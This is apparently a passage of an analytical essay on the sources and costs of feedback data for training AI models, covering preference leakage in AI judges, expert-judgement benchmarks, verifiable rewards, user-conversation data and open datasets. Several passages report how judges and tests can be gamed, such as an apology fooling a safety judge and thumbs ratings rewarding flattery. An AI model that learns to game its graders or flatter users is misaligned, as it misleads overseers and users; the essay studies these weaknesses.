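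*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge model can still be biased when a developer avoids the most obvious conflict, which is a model grading its own answers. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a model because that model learned from the judge or from a related model.

Researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. Both large models then judged the two copies' answers against each other. Suppose GPT-4o picks the copy trained on its own answers 60% of the time, and Gemini picks that same copy 40% of the time. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the mean of this excess and Gemini's excess for the copy trained on Gemini's answers. In the experiment, the score was 23.6%.

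The bias faded as the relationship became more distant:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no bias towards their respective student models. The bias was also much weaker, at 5.2%, when the large models only chose between responses and the developer trained on those choices with DPO. Buying or generating example answers therefore carries more of this risk than generating preference pairs. Li and colleagues tested models from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

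The judges could not reliably recognise their student models' writing, but a small classifier told the students apart 82% of the time. Style contributed to leakage, the judges' bias towards their own students. In a follow-up test, rewriting the responses to remove stylistic habits cut the leakage score for one pair of models from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage also tended to be worse on subjective questions. A developer can switch to an unrelated judge only if it knows which models wrote its training data, and it won't know if annotators have secretly pasted in a chatbot's answers.

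AI judges are also easy to fool. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which an apology was enough to make a safety judge classify unsafe text as harmless. A chatbot trained on such a judge's scores could learn to apologise rather than to be safe. Chehbouni and colleagues also say that researchers usually defend AI judges by showing that they agree with human ratings, without checking that those ratings measure the right thing. Three papers tested judges on the same set of summaries, but each used different instructions for rating fluency.

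### Judging research proposals

Subjective judgement by specialists is some of the most expensive human data, so it matters whether a model can supply it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear winner. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, while another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

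With 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both sides, because the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model wrote very little before deciding.

The human labels were not cheap or easy to get either. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions, and 68% after they talked through disagreements and kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. A developer that paid experts for quick, separate comparisons would have bought labels hardly better than chance.

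Model judges can also be far too lenient. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt caught only 5.4% of the research proposals that experts considered unsound. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. This is an older open model, and newer ones may be stricter. But deciding how strict a judge should be still requires examples that experts have already judged.

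### Permission to use the best judges

Developers may not be allowed to use another company's model as a judge, however accurate it is. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restrict customers from using a model's output to develop competing models. These companies can use their own models as judges, but a smaller competitor that uses them risks losing its account or facing a claim for breach of contract. The terms are hard to enforce, because a list of verdicts ("A", "B", "A") doesn't show who or what produced it.

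Developers can avoid this restriction by using open models such as DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025 under a licence that allows others to train on its output. A developer with little money can therefore get AI feedback legally, though not necessarily from the strongest judge. The restriction resembles the one in Reddit's terms, except that here the sellers are AI developers who want to keep their data from competitors.

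### Tasks that a program can check

Some training doesn't need people to judge the model's responses. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts dates. A program runs the model's code on 50 lists and gives a reward of 1 if every list comes out in order and 0 if not. The reward therefore isn't affected by annotators' taste, their inattention or the mix of people hired. The same approach works for mathematics problems with known answers, and for instructions such as "use no more than 100 words".

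People still have to write the problems and tests beforehand, and a poor test rewards the wrong thing. If all 50 lists contain dates from the same year, for example, a function that ignores the year gets full marks. But one good test can grade millions of attempts, so this work costs very little per judgement.

Parts of alignment fit this approach too. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce specific failures in other models. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and measured the result on safety benchmarks. Anthropic considers this work comparatively safe to automate because success is measured with an objective benchmark rather than judged by a person who might miss an error. But the benchmark only measures whether a model shows less of a behaviour that somebody has already defined as a failure. People have to decide how much flattery is too much, for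 example, before anyone can write a test for it.

Ordinary work often lacks such tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) argue in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is, partly because they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Their research group, Epoch AI, tests models on its own everyday tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The leading models averaged 65% in October 2026.

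Questions of value are even harder to check with a program. A program can check whether a letter to a tenant cites the right deadline, but not whether it is needlessly frightening. Tenants and landlords may disagree about that, and no test can show that one group is wrong. Demand for specialist rubrics comes largely from cases between these two, where experts can list what a good answer must contain but a program can't check for it.

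### Conversations that developers already have

Chatbot users provide judgements without being recruited or paid, and the number of judgements depends mainly on how many users a developer has. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a week and users rate one in a thousand, the developer collects 100,000 ratings in that week. Skywork's annotators took about nine months to check that many pairs. At the same rating rate, a start-up with 100,000 conversations a week would get 100 ratings.

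The terms of the main chatbots have moved towards collecting more user data. OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they turn the setting off. Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default until it announced in August 2025 that it would do the same with Claude. Existing users had to choose on a screen where permission was already switched on, and Anthropic keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years instead of 30 days. In September 2025, Google began using a sample of the files people upload to Gemini to improve its services, also with a setting to opt out. At OpenAI and Anthropic, users who have opted out can still share a conversation with the company by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down on it.

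Developers don't appear to publish how many users opt out or who they are. People who discuss their health or their clients have more reason to opt out, and people who never open the settings are included by default. The gap is clearer for business customers, whose data all three companies exclude from training unless the customer agrees otherwise. A lawyer's conversations on her firm's account are therefore left out by default, even when a student's conversations about the same statute are included. User data is likely to be scarcest for the professional work that developers pay annotators the most to do.

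A conversation also shows what a user asked more clearly than what they would have preferred. A user who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up. Thumbs ratings are more direct, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o showed that they can reward flattery, and dishonest users can submit false ratings. To collect preference pairs, the developer has to show users two responses and ask them to choose, which most people won't tolerate very often.

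Votes from Chatbot Arena give some idea of what models can learn from such data. Liu and colleagues trained separate reward models on about 40 public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 Arena votes was the best at predicting human preferences, at 69.4%, but that test also consists of Arena votes. Its average over seven tests was only 61.7, compared with 68.8 for a model trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge. It did especially badly on a test of whether style misleads a reward model, scoring 58.4 against the UltraFeedback model's 71.8. Users' votes predict the votes of similar users well, but they are a poor guide to which answer is correct.

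### Open substitutes

Researchers without a product must find other ways to get this kind of data. In 2024 the WildChat project offered people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations, and released a million of them. The dataset shows what people ask a chatbot when nobody sets them a task. But it contains no ratings, so anyone who wants preference pairs from it has to pay people or run an AI judge. The team also had to pay for the computing for the chats, an expense that a company recovers from its subscribers.

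Nvidia, by contrast, pays annotators to compare or rate responses for its HelpSteer datasets, then gives the data away. The third version has about 40,000 comparisons, in English and several other languages. In Skywork's tests, a reward model trained on it averaged 68.2, almost the same as one trained on UltraFeedback's AI judgements. A model trained on its predecessor, HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 comparisons, averaged 63.6. These scores show that paying people doesn't guarantee a more useful dataset, but they don't settle whether human or machine labels are better, because the datasets also differ in size and subject.

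All the public datasets combined scored 68.9, lower than the best single dataset at 69.4. Open research needs careful checking, which made Skywork's version of the same material valuable, more than it needs additional pairs.

### What developers can stop buying

The case against buying human data is strongest where answers are right or wrong. A developer has little reason to pay annotators to compare solutions that a program can check, or to label large amounts of routine text one item at a time. That money is better spent on good tests or a small set of carefully checked examples. Unaided comparisons by crowdworkers look like the easiest purchase to give up, since they added only 0.4 points in Skywork's experiment.

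The small checked set is much harder to replace. Without it, Skywork's AI judges produced almost no improvement, and a developer would have no independent way to notice that a judge is biased towards related models. Specialists' opinions on open-ended work are also still worth buying, at least when the specialists have time to think and discuss. Better AI judges may change this, which a developer can test by repeating Skywork's comparison with current models.

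Making AI judges more accurate can't settle whose preferences should count. Even if a model accurately predicted a pensioner's answer, she might not accept the prediction in place of being asked. Developers also have little conversation data from people who rarely use chatbots, so they have to recruit them.

The savings will not reach all developers equally. A company with a popular chatbot and a leading model can collect feedback from its own users and rate responses with its own model, then spend its annotation budget on the few labels it can't get any other way. A small developer has few users and may not be allowed to train on ratings from the best models, so it depends more on open models, public datasets and whatever human data it can afford.
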